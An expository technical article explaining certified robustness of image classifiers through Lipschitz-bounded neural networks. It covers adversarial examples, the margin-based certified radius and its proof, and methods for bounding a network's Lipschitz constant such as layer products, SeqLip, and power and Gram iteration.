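# Certified robustness from Lipschitz-bounded neural networks

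## Adversarial perturbations and what a certificate promises

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no sufficiently small change to an input can alter a classifier's prediction. One way to get this guarantee is to build or train a neural network whose output provably changes no faster than a known rate. The smallest such rate is the network's Lipschitz constant. Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

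A neural classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and passes the list through a sequence of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a nonlinear function to every entry. The most common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The margin is the highest logit minus the second highest.

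### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes too small to see could make neural networks misclassify images. For a given image and a wrong class, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would make the network assign that class while every pixel value stayed between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. The search succeeded on every sample for every network they studied, including AlexNet, a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Over 64 AlexNet images the average distortion was about 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 levels that separate black from white in an 8-bit image. They named the altered images adversarial examples. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts that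 a group led by Battista Biggio had independently shown that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks in a similar way.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. One of the small networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on MNIST, a set of 28×28 greyscale handwritten digits, misclassified every training digit after adversarial distortions averaging 0.058 per pixel. The same network made no errors when they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a standard deviation of 0.3 produced only 5% errors. So a classifier can look stable in ordinary use, or in a test with noisy images, and still have an adversarial example close to every input.

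In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why tiny changes can matter so much, using only a linear score, a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose the sum has n weights of average magnitude m, and an attacker moves every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score. The score then rises by εmn. This total grows with the number of pixels, and images have thousands of them. Neural networks are far from linear overall, but many of their parts behave almost linearly. An attack that takes one step in the direction of the gradient's sign raised one MNIST network's error rate to 89.4%. On an ImageNet photograph, the same attack changed the GoogLeNet classifier's prediction by shifting each colour value by a single 8-bit level.

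### Surviving an attack proves little

One defense is to attack the classifier during training and teach it the right answers. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this, the error rate under their one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But that result covers only one attack, and a better search for perturbations might find some that fool the classifier on the other 82.1% of the images.

In general, accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that stay correctly classified under every allowed perturbation. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) presents its results as upper bounds, where a lower figure means a stronger attack, and reports that an improved attack showed robustness had been overestimated. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized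 Smoothing*, list several studies in which stronger attacks broke defences that had looked sound, and they observe that a failed attack shows only that that attack found nothing. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, also want a proof because a model that passes today's evaluations may fail against a future attack.

Adversarial training alone does not solve this problem. Ideally it would minimise the worst loss that any allowed perturbation of each training image could cause. In practice it uses an attack to approximate that worst case, so, as Brau and colleagues point out, it minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The resulting network may be very robust, but attack results alone cannot establish that it is.

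### The certified radius and its scale

To prove anything about "small" changes one has to fix a measure of size. The results here use the L2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length. For a perturbation δ with entries δ₁, …, δ_d it is

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²).

The L2 ball of radius ε around an image contains all inputs whose Euclidean distance from it is at most ε. A certified radius is a distance within which the prediction provably does not change. The true safe distance may be larger, since the proof may use loose bounds.

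Two percentages summarise a classifier's performance on a test set. Clean accuracy is ordinary accuracy on unperturbed images. Certified accuracy at ε, which many papers call certified robust accuracy, is the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least ε. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes. Their figures amount to a clean accuracy of 61.2% and a certified accuracy of 52.0% at ε = 36/255. The gap of about nine points comes from images that the network classified correctly but that their method could not certify. Some of those images may have adversarial examples within ε, while others may be safe but the proof was too weak to show it. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack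 is an upper bound.

A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 pixels, three colours), here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With a perturbation budget of 36/255, or about 0.141, an attacker can change one value by 36 of the 255 levels, or every value by only about 0.65 of a level. An 8-bit file cannot store fractions of a level, but the attacker could instead change 1,296 values by one level each, since 36² = 1,296.

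On ImageNet a common radius is ε = 1, much larger than on CIFAR. Cohen and colleagues note that it allows one pixel to change by 255 levels, ten by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image, each value can change by about 0.66 of a level, nearly the same as on CIFAR. A shift of one full level everywhere, like the one that fooled GoogLeNet, would have an L2 norm of about 1.5 at this resolution and would fall outside the ball.

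The radius 36/255 was converted from a limit on each value. Earlier work limited the change to each value separately, to 2/255 on CIFAR for instance, and Wong and colleagues wanted an L2 ball of roughly the same volume. They multiplied the per-value limit by √(d/π), where d is the number of dimensions. On MNIST, with d = 784, a limit of 0.1 becomes ε = 1.58. On CIFAR, 36/255 matches d = 1,024, the number of pixels. Counting all 3,072 colour values would have given about 0.245. The radius is a convention and isn't based on any study of what people can see.

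The MNIST radius has a natural upper limit. If two images of different digits were less than 2ε apart, the point midway between them would be within ε of both, and no classifier could be correct and certified at ε on both images. Wong and colleagues report that any two digits in the data are at least 3.24 apart, so ε = 1.58 is just under half that distance.

### Stable, which is not the same as correct

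A certificate does not guarantee that the prediction is right. If a network labels a truck as a ship with a certified radius of 0.5, it will keep that wrong label under every perturbation up to that size. Brau and colleagues stress that certifying correctness would require access to the true label at the moment of prediction, which no current method has. A program that labels every image "ship" has an infinite certified radius at every input, but on CIFAR-10, where the classes are equally common, its clean accuracy and its certified accuracy at every ε are both 10%. Papers therefore count only images that are both correctly classified and certified.

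The guarantee also does not cover changes outside the ball, even if they look harmless to a person. For example, brightening a CIFAR image by ten levels moves it an L2 distance of about 2.2, which is about fifteen times the usual radius of 36/255.

Being robust is also different from being provably robust. A heavily trained network may resist every small perturbation, with no practical way to prove it. A two-class linear classifier is trivial to certify because a simple formula gives the exact distance from any input to the decision boundary, but those distances may be tiny.

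### Three ways to obtain a certificate

Solver-based verification translates the network and the allowed perturbations into a system of constraints, then uses a general-purpose solver to check whether any perturbation in the ball changes the prediction. A complete solver always finds the answer if it has enough time. However, Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows explosively with the size of the network. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, and even those networks had to be trained in a way that limited what they could express. Incomplete verifiers need less computation. They enclose the set of outputs that the perturbed inputs can reach in a larger set of simpler shape, and issue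 a certificate if no output in the larger set changes the prediction. Otherwise they issue no certificate, although the input may be safe.

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. It works with any underlying network, but its certificate holds only with high probability and requires many evaluations per image.

A Lipschitz bound limits how quickly the logits can change anywhere, so the margin at an input directly gives a certified radius. The certificate is deterministic and, once the bound is known, takes one pass through the network to compute.

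### The Lipschitz constant

For a function f of one variable, the Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L such that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y| for all x and y.

For a smooth function, L is the steepest slope, so f(x) = 3x has L = 3. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line because it keeps getting steeper. The ReLU has L = 1.

The sigmoid, f(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), shows how a Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee. Its constant is its steepest slope, 1/4, which occurs at x = 0, where its value is 0.5. Suppose x starts at 0 and an alarm sounds when the value reaches 0.6. The value must rise by 0.1 at a rate of at most 1/4, so no change in x smaller than 0.4 can set off the alarm. (The exact distance is about 0.405.) If we knew only that the slope never exceeds 1, which is also true, we could guarantee a distance of only 0.1. Any number that is provably at least as large as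 the Lipschitz constant is a Lipschitz bound, and a loose bound gives a valid but needlessly small radius. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrects earlier literature that gave the loose bound of 1 as the sigmoid's constant.

The same definition applies to a network, with L2 distances in place of absolute values, so the output never moves more than L times as far as the input. A network with L at most 1 is 1-Lipschitz. A large margin means little without some control over L. Brau and colleagues measured the margin of a standard ResNet-56 while moving away from one CIFAR-10 image. The margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, half the usual radius. A 1-Lipschitz classifier had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

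The paper that named adversarial examples also introduced this explanation of fragility. Szegedy and colleagues treated a network as a chain of layers and bounded the Lipschitz constant of each one. For a layer with weight matrix W followed by a ReLU, the bound is the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value, which is the most that W can stretch any vector. If layer k can stretch a perturbation by at most L_k, a network of K layers can stretch it by at most the product L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K. Their bounds for AlexNet's eight weight layers range from 2.75 to 11, but the product is about 793,000, without counting the normalisation layers. This bound does not rule out a perturbation of length 0.001 moving the logits by almost 800.

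The product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds can overstate how much the network stretches a perturbation, because the network reaches it only if every layer stretches the perturbation as much as possible. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a bound that is small compared with the margin rules them out. They suggested penalising the bounds during training to improve accuracy on new data, rather than to provide a certificate.

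## The certificate: dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant

If the logit vector of a classifier has a Lipschitz bound L, one division turns the margin at an input into a certified radius:

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L).

Suppose L = 1 and the two highest logits for a CIFAR-10 image are 3.1 and 2.6. The margin is 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. Papers usually report CIFAR-10 results at ε = 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which are about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. The prediction is therefore certified at the first two radii but not at 108/255, which needs a margin of about 0.599.

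### Why the prediction cannot change

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives a short proof of the formula. The version below compares the winning class with one other class at a time.

Let F_i(x) be the logit of class i at the input x. The network predicts class c at x with margin M, so F_c(x) − F_j(x) ≥ M for every other class j. An attacker adds a perturbation δ to x, which changes logit i by a_i = F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x).

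1. After the perturbation, the lead of c over j is F_c(x) − F_j(x) + a_c − a_j. This is at least M − |a_c| − |a_j|.
2. The logit vector moves at most L times as far as the input, so the squares of all the changes a_i add up to at most L²‖δ‖². Dropping every term except two leaves a_c² + a_j² ≤ L²‖δ‖².
3. For any two numbers, (|a_c| + |a_j|)² ≤ 2(a_c² + a_j²), because the right side exceeds the left by (|a_c| − |a_j|)², which is never negative. Taking square roots and using step 2 gives |a_c| + |a_j| ≤ √2 · L‖δ‖.
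4. The lead of c over j is therefore at least M − √2 · L‖δ‖, which is positive whenever ‖δ‖ < M/(√2 · L). The argument works for every rival j, so c still wins.

The √2 comes from step 3. An attacker closes the gap with the least movement of the logit vector by pushing the winning logit down and the rival logit up by the same amount t. The gap then shrinks by 2t, while the logit vector moves only √(t² + t²) = √2 · t. In the example, the two logits could meet at 2.85 after moving 0.25 each, which moves the logit vector by √2 · 0.25 ≈ 0.354.

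The factor depends on what L describes. If we know only that each logit is L-Lipschitz, both logits could change by the full L‖δ‖ at once, so the √2 becomes 2. Brau and colleagues need this larger factor when they derive the certificate of randomised smoothing from a Lipschitz bound. A two-class network with a single output score, whose sign decides the class, needs no factor, so the radius is the absolute value of the score divided by L.

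The certificate depends only on the logits and L, so the certifier in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, by Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), can check an output without the image that produced it. The certifier requires a strict inequality because two logits can tie at exactly the certified radius.

### A large margin can be worthless

Multiplying all the logits by ten changes neither the certified radius nor which perturbations fool the network. The logits 3.1 and 2.6 become 31 and 26, the margin becomes 5, L becomes 10, and the radius is still 0.354. The apparent confidence does increase. If these are the only two classes, softmax, the usual conversion from logits to probabilities, gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 62% before the multiplication and 99% after it.

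The ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues measured is a real example of this. Its margin of 10.2 falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average drop of about 146 per unit of distance, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 146/√2, or about 103. On the same image, the 1-Lipschitz classifier's certified radius of about 0.24 corresponds to a margin of 0.34, one thirtieth of the ResNet's.

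### One constant for each pair of classes

The single constant L bounds how much the whole logit vector can change, including changes unrelated to the two classes being compared. Using a separate constant for each pair of classes gives a tighter certificate.

Most classifiers end in a linear layer. Let g(x) be the vector that the earlier layers compute, and let L_g be a Lipschitz bound for those layers. The last layer has one row of weights w_i and one constant b_i per class, and the logit is F_i(x) = w_i · g(x) + b_i. The lead of class c over class j is then

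F_c(x) − F_j(x) = (w_c − w_j) · g(x) + b_c − b_j.

A perturbation δ moves g(x) by at most L_g‖δ‖. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product with w_c − w_j changes by at most that distance times the length of w_c − w_j. Class c therefore stays ahead of class j under every perturbation shorter than

(F_c(x) − F_j(x)) / (L_g · ‖w_c − w_j‖).

The certified radius is the smallest of these values over all rival classes. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this version in their experiments, and Tobler and colleagues proved it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

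Let L = L_g · ‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of the last weight matrix. The pairwise radius is never smaller than the radius from this single constant, because ‖w_c − w_j‖ is at most √2 · ‖W‖. The pairwise radius can be much larger. Suppose L_g = 1 and the classes truck, car and ship have logits 3.1, 2.6 and 2.0. Their rows in W all have length 1. The truck and car rows point in similar directions, with a dot product of 0.8, and each has a dot product of −0.5 with the ship row.

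The difference between the truck and car rows has length √(2 − 1.6) = 0.632, so the car logit cannot overtake the truck logit within a radius of 0.5/0.632 = 0.791. The difference between the truck and ship rows has length √3 = 1.732, so the ship logit cannot overtake the truck logit within 1.1/1.732 = 0.635. The certified radius is the smaller value, 0.635, which comes from the ship class even though it has the lowest logit. With the single constant, the spectral norm of the last matrix is about 1.487 and the radius is only 0.238. For the same network and output, the pairwise version certifies the image at 108/255, while the single constant certifies it only at 36/255.

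### Last-layer normalisation

Designers of 1-Lipschitz networks used to make every layer orthogonal, including the last. The last layer's rows then have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so the difference between any two rows has length √2, and the pairwise formula reduces to the margin divided by √2.

Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) argue in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* that this design makes training harder when there are many classes. Each row must keep its length, so training can raise a class's logit only by turning that class's row. The other rows must then turn too, to stay at right angles, which disturbs what the layer has learned about the other classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, each row must stay at right angles to 99 others.

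The pairwise certificate is valid for any last layer, so the constraint is unnecessary. However, when Singla and colleagues left the last layer free, its rows often grew long. Long rows usually differ more from each other, which makes the radii smaller. Their solution, last-layer normalisation, divides each row by its length before computing the logits but lets it point in any direction. The difference between any two rows then has length at most 2, and the rows of similar classes can lie close together. On CIFAR-100, this raised the clean accuracy of their LipConvnet-15 network by 4.80 percentage points and its certified accuracy at 36/255 by 4.71 points. The gain in both supports their account, since merely trading accuracy for robustness would have lowered clean accuracy.

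In *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*, Singla and Feizi (2022) replaced the last linear layer with a small one-hidden-layer network. If the earlier layers, g, are 1-Lipschitz, a perturbation of length r at the input moves g(x) by at most r, so any radius certified for the small network around g(x) also holds around x. The small network needs its own certification method, and at first the radii were often very small. Clean and certified accuracy both improved once Singla and Feizi trained the small network on adversarial perturbations of g(x) and penalised its curvature.

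### The units of the input

To interpret a radius, we need to know the scale of the pixel values. Many image networks first standardise the input by subtracting an average from each colour value and dividing by a standard deviation s. The subtraction shifts all images equally, so it doesn't change the distances between them, but the division multiplies those distances by 1/s.

Suppose s = 0.25 for all three colours, and a designer has shown that L = 1 for the layers after standardisation. The bound with respect to the original pixels is then 1/0.25 = 4. This reduces the radius from 0.354 to 0.088, which is too small even for 36/255. A certificate that left out the standardisation step would overstate the radius fourfold. If the three colours have different standard deviations, the smallest one gives the largest multiplier and therefore the safe bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues likewise use the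 largest multiplier as the Lipschitz constant of batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each of its inputs separately.

### Using the slope near one input

The formulas so far use bounds that hold for all inputs. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017), published a year before the paper by Tsuzuku and colleagues, gave a certificate based on the slope near a single input.

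Choose a distance R and consider the L2 ball of radius R around x. For each rival j, let G_j(R) be the largest length that the gradient of F_c − F_j reaches anywhere in the ball. This is the steepest rate at which the lead of c over j can fall there. The prediction cannot change within the smaller of two numbers: R itself, and the smallest value over all rivals of

(F_c(x) − F_j(x)) / G_j(R).

The proof follows the straight line from x to x + δ. The lead falls by at most G_j(R) per unit of distance, so it cannot reach zero until the perturbation is at least as long as the lead at x divided by G_j(R). The certified radius cannot exceed R because G_j(R) bounds the slope only inside the ball of radius R. A larger ball may also include steeper regions, which would increase G_j(R). For example, suppose there is one rival, the lead is 0.5, and the slope is at most 1 within a distance of 0.4 but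 reaches 2 within a distance of 1. Choosing R = 0.4 certifies a radius of 0.4, while R = 1 certifies only 0.25. The theorem allows any R, so one chooses the R that gives the largest certified radius.

If R grows without limit, the result becomes a global certificate. Luo and colleagues state the standard fact that the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function on a convex domain, such as the space of all inputs, is the largest length its gradient reaches. In this limit, G_j(R) therefore becomes the Lipschitz constant of the lead F_c − F_j. For a network that ends in a linear layer, this constant is at most L_g · ‖w_c − w_j‖, which gives the pairwise formula. If the logit vector is L-Lipschitz, the constant is at most √2 · L, which gives the margin theorem.

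Hein and Andriushchenko argued against using global bounds because an ideal robust classifier is almost constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. Its global constant reflects only the sharp changes, but most inputs lie far from them. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global bounds that Szegedy and colleagues' method would give. But they worked out the local bound only for networks with one hidden layer, using a smooth substitute for the ReLU, and they warned that the amount of computation rises rapidly with more layers. A local bound also has to be recomputed for every input, unlike a global bound.

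The factor of eight combines two kinds of slack. A global bound may be loose because the network is steepest far from the input, or because the calculation overstates the steepest slope. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the two separately on a small, ordinarily trained network. Their computed bound was about 39.9 times the global Lipschitz constant, which was only 1.13 times the typical local one. Another factor of 1.82 separated the radius based on the local constant from the smallest adversarial perturbation an attack could find. These figures are rough, since they estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they found, but they suggest that nearly all the loss on this network came from the calculation of L and very little from using a global constant.

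When they trained the same architecture to keep its margins large relative to the computed bound, the three factors fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. That radius is larger than the median perturbation the attack needed to fool the ordinary network, which was 0.97.

### When the certificate is exact

The sharp transitions in Hein and Andriushchenko's argument are also avoidable, at least in principle. Consider a two-class classifier with a single 1-Lipschitz score F, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where F is zero. If x* is the point on the boundary nearest to x, then F(x*) = 0 and

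|F(x)| = |F(x) − F(x*)| ≤ ‖x − x*‖.

The certified radius |F(x)| is therefore never more than the true distance to the boundary. The two are equal if the score falls at a rate of exactly 1 along the whole path from x to x*. A classifier with this property at every input is a signed distance classifier. Its score is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. No larger radius could be certified, because some perturbation of length |F(x)| reaches the boundary.

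The simplest case is a linear score divided by the length of its weight vector, (w · x + b)/‖w‖. This is the signed distance from x to the decision boundary, so the certificate is exact. Hein and Andriushchenko note that their bound is also exact for linear classifiers with any number of classes. If we halve the normalized score, it is still 1-Lipschitz and classifies every input as before, so the certificates remain valid, but every certified radius is half what it could be.

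Every decision boundary between two classes has a signed distance function. This function is 1-Lipschitz, because moving an input by some length cannot change its distance to a fixed set by more than that length. Singla and Feizi use the same fact about distances to design pooling layers, which reduce the size of an image's representation. For two classes, then, a global limit of 1 on the slope does not rule out any decision boundary and need not shrink any certificate. A classifier that is flat almost everywhere and steep at the boundary can be replaced by one that slopes steadily and makes the same decisions. The difficulty is finding a network that can represent such a function and a training method that reaches it.

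Brau and colleagues show that F equals the signed distance near the boundary if F is smooth and its gradient has length exactly 1 throughout an open region containing the boundary, a condition that designers can aim for. Ordinary 1-Lipschitz networks guarantee only that the gradient's length is at most 1, so their certificates may be smaller than the true distance wherever the score changes more slowly.

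Having more than two classes adds another source of slack, because the margin divided by √2 is exact only if the winning logit and its rival move by equal and opposite amounts while all the others stay fixed. In *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019), a network built from orthogonal layers had a clean accuracy of 72.16% on CIFAR-10 and a certified accuracy of 58.26% at ε = 36/255. Its accuracy under projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps, was 64.12%. All sources of slack together therefore lowered its certified accuracy by at most about six points.

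### What an L2 radius leaves out

Many attacks limit the largest change to any single pixel value, which is the maximum norm of the perturbation. If each of a perturbation's d entries has size at most t, its L2 norm is at most t√d, with equality when every entry has size t. A certified L2 radius of r therefore guarantees a radius of only r/√d in the maximum norm.

On CIFAR, d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. The radius of 0.354 from the first example becomes 0.0064, or about 1.6 of the 255 levels. This rules out an attack that changes every value by one level, but not by two. Ruling out a two-level change would require an L2 radius of 0.435, slightly more than the 108/255 at the upper end of the usual range.

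Converting a certificate in this way is valid but gives a weak guarantee. Tsuzuku and colleagues' median radius of 1.02 corresponds to only 0.036 in the maximum norm. They acknowledge that Kolter and Wong, using the same architecture and a method that needed much more computation, had certified more than 94% of examples at 0.1 in that norm. The opposite conversion is also weak. A maximum-norm guarantee of 0.1 implies an L2 radius of only 0.1, because an attacker may put the entire change into one pixel. An L2 radius of 1.02 rules out every attack on a single greyscale pixel, since no pixel can change by more than 1. Tsuzuku and colleagues could guarantee this for more than half of their test images.

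Small shifts and rotations, like small changes in brightness, can fall far outside the L2 ball. A handwritten "1" in MNIST can be approximated as a white vertical line on a black background, 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide. If the line moves sideways by one pixel, 20 pixels change from white to black and 20 from black to white. The L2 distance is √40, or about 6.3, which is four times the usual MNIST radius of 1.58. Rotating the line by ten degrees about its centre moves the four rows at each end by more than a pixel, and those eight rows alone give a distance of at least 3.4. The digit is still clearly a "1", but a certificate at 1.58 does not rule out a different prediction for the shifted or rotated image.

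## Computing an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant

The product of layer bounds that Szegedy and colleagues used takes a fraction of a second to compute, even for large networks. But for ordinarily trained networks, it is usually far larger than the true Lipschitz constant, which shrinks the certified radius by the same factor.

### Multiplying the layers' constants

Suppose a network applies a layer f and then a layer g, with Lipschitz constants L_f and L_g. For any two inputs x and y,

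‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L_g · ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L_g · L_f · ‖x − y‖.

The Lipschitz constant of the two layers together is therefore at most L_g · L_f. Repeating the argument shows that the Lipschitz constant of any number of layers together is at most the product of their individual constants.

A linear layer computes Wx + b. The vector b cancels when we subtract the outputs for two inputs x and y, which leaves W(x − y), so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ, shows why this is the spectral norm. The matrices U and V are orthogonal, so they preserve lengths, and Σ is diagonal with the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. No vector can grow by more than a factor of σ₁, and a vector that Vᵀ turns onto the first axis grows by exactly that factor.

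Applying the ReLU to every entry of a vector never increases an L2 distance, because the ReLU has a constant of 1. Other layers without weights can have constants above 1, such as max pooling, which replaces each window of an image with its largest value. If the windows are 3×3 and start two pixels apart, one pixel can lie in four of them. Changing that pixel can change all four outputs by as much as the pixel itself changes, which gives a constant of √4 = 2.

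### Why the product overshoots

The matrix diag(2, 0.5) doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and diag(0.5, 2) does the opposite. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so multiplying the norms gives an upper bound of 4 on the Lipschitz constant of their composition. But applying one after the other returns every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Adding a ReLU between them sets negative coordinates to zero and leaves the constant at 1. For a chain of ten such pairs, the product bound is 4¹⁰, more than a million, while the true constant is still 1.

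The direction one layer stretches most tends not to line up with the direction the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, analysed the case where these directions are random and each layer has one dominant singular value. In that case, even the pattern of active ReLUs that preserves the most stretch passes on only about 1/π of it from one layer to the next. A network with five linear layers has four such transitions, so the product of the layers' spectral norms overestimates the Lipschitz constant by a factor of about π⁴, or nearly 100.

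Virmaux and Scaman trained small networks on two-dimensional inputs, where a grid search can find the steepest slope fairly accurately. Their improved method, SeqLip, accounts for the mismatch between each pair of neighbouring layers.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

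From four layers to ten, the steepest slope found by the search rises less than threefold, while the product bound rises almost 600-fold. SeqLip gives a tighter estimate, but at ten layers it is still about 144 times the slope found by the search. For larger layers, SeqLip has to use a greedy search for the worst pattern of ReLUs, which may miss that pattern, so the result is no longer a guaranteed bound.

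*Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes other sources of error in the product bound. The function ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)) is zero for every x, yet its product bound is one million. Badly balanced weights can also inflate the bound. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the network's function unchanged but can make the product bound much larger. The product also leaves out the biases, which determine which neurons can be active at the same time.

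### Residual blocks

Many image networks consist of residual blocks, which compute x + g(x), where g is a short stack of layers. By the triangle inequality, the Lipschitz constant of a sum of functions is at most the sum of their constants. The identity has a constant of 1, so the block's constant is at most 1 + Lip(g).

The bound 1 + Lip(g) for a residual block x + g(x) assumes the worst case, in which a change in x always changes g(x) in the same direction. If g(x) = −0.5x, the block computes 0.5x and has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, but the formula gives 1.5. The bound is never below 1, and the bounds of successive blocks multiply. Fifty blocks with Lip(g) = 1 have a combined bound of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, even if g cancels part of x in every block.

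A better formula uses the fact that a ReLU never decreases when its input increases. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, consider blocks of the form Hx + G · ReLU(Wx), for which the simple bound is ‖H‖ + ‖G‖‖W‖. They split the ReLU into a linear part, ½z, and a remainder, ½|z|, whose Lipschitz constant is only ½. Combining the linear part with H gives the bound

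‖H + ½GW‖ + ½‖G‖‖W‖,

which is never larger than the simple one. For the one-dimensional block x − ReLU(x), we have H = W = 1 and G = −1. The simple bound is 2, while the new one is ½ + ½ = 1, the exact constant. Their method, LipLT, extends this idea to several layers.

### Power iteration and Gram iteration

All of these bounds depend on spectral norms. A full singular value decomposition gives the norm directly but is slow for large matrices, so most software uses an iterative method.

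Power iteration starts from a random vector v, repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWv, and rescales it to length 1. Each round multiplies the component of v along the i-th singular direction by σᵢ², so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates. The estimate of that singular value is ‖Wv‖, which can never exceed the true value because v has length 1.

Gram iteration, which Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, introduced for this purpose, works on the matrix itself. It replaces W with WᵀW, then applies the same operation to the result, and so on. Each round squares all the singular values. The method then takes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which also equals the square root of the sum of all squared singular values. This is at least as large as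 the biggest singular value. Taking a root at the end undoes the repeated squaring, so after k rounds the estimate is

(σ₁^p + σ₂^p + …)^(1/p), with p = 2^(k+1).

The smaller singular values make this sum too large, but their share of it shrinks very quickly as p grows.

The matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has spectral norm √45 ≈ 6.7082, because WᵀW has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25) and eigenvalues 45 and 5. Power iteration starting from v = (1, 0) gives a first estimate of ‖Wv‖ = ‖(3, 4)‖ = 5. The first estimate from Gram iteration is the Frobenius norm of W, √(9 + 16 + 25) = √50 ≈ 7.0711.

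| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0000 | 7.0711 |
| 1 | 6.6717 | 6.7288 |
| 2 | 6.7077 | 6.7083 |

A certificate needs an upper bound on L, because the certified radius is computed by dividing by L and an estimate that is too small makes the radius too large. Power iteration can also fail badly from an unlucky starting vector. If it starts from a multiple of (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the direction this matrix stretches most, it returns √5 ≈ 2.236 in every round in exact arithmetic. A random start makes this very unlikely, but no fixed number of rounds guarantees an accurate estimate.

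On random matrices of size 2,000 × 1,000, Delattre and colleagues found that power iteration's estimates were on average 3.3% too low after 10 rounds and 0.14% too low after 100. Gram iteration's estimates were only 0.0007% too high after 10 rounds, which took less than a fifth of the time of 100 rounds of power iteration. If the estimate for every layer of a 50-layer network were 0.14% too low, the certified radii would be about 7% too large.

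The matrix entries grow so fast during Gram iteration that the program must rescale the matrix in every round. It must also undo the scaling at the end, or the result is no longer an upper bound. Rounding errors can also push a computed value below the true norm. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tracks these errors and proves that the result never underestimates the norm.

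### Convolutions

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. This operation is linear, so the layer is equivalent to multiplying by a matrix. For a 32×32 image with 64 input and 64 output channels, the matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns, or about 4.3 billion entries.

Power iteration can run without writing out the matrix W. Scaman and Virmaux obtain WᵀWv as the gradient of ½‖Wv‖², which standard deep-learning software computes automatically. Gram iteration uses the matrix itself, so it requires a way to break the convolution into smaller pieces.

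The Fourier transform splits the layer's matrix into small matrices if the convolution is circular, meaning that the kernel wraps around to the opposite edge when it reaches the border. A circular convolution adds up shifted copies of its input, and shifting a wave changes only its phase, so a wave of any frequency comes out as a wave of the same frequency. With several channels, each frequency has its own small matrix, which maps the wave's strengths in the input channels to its strengths in the output channels. Because different frequencies never mix, the layer's spectral norm is the largest spectral norm of these small matrices. In the example above, one huge matrix becomes 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64, and a graphics processor can run Gram iteration on all of them at once.

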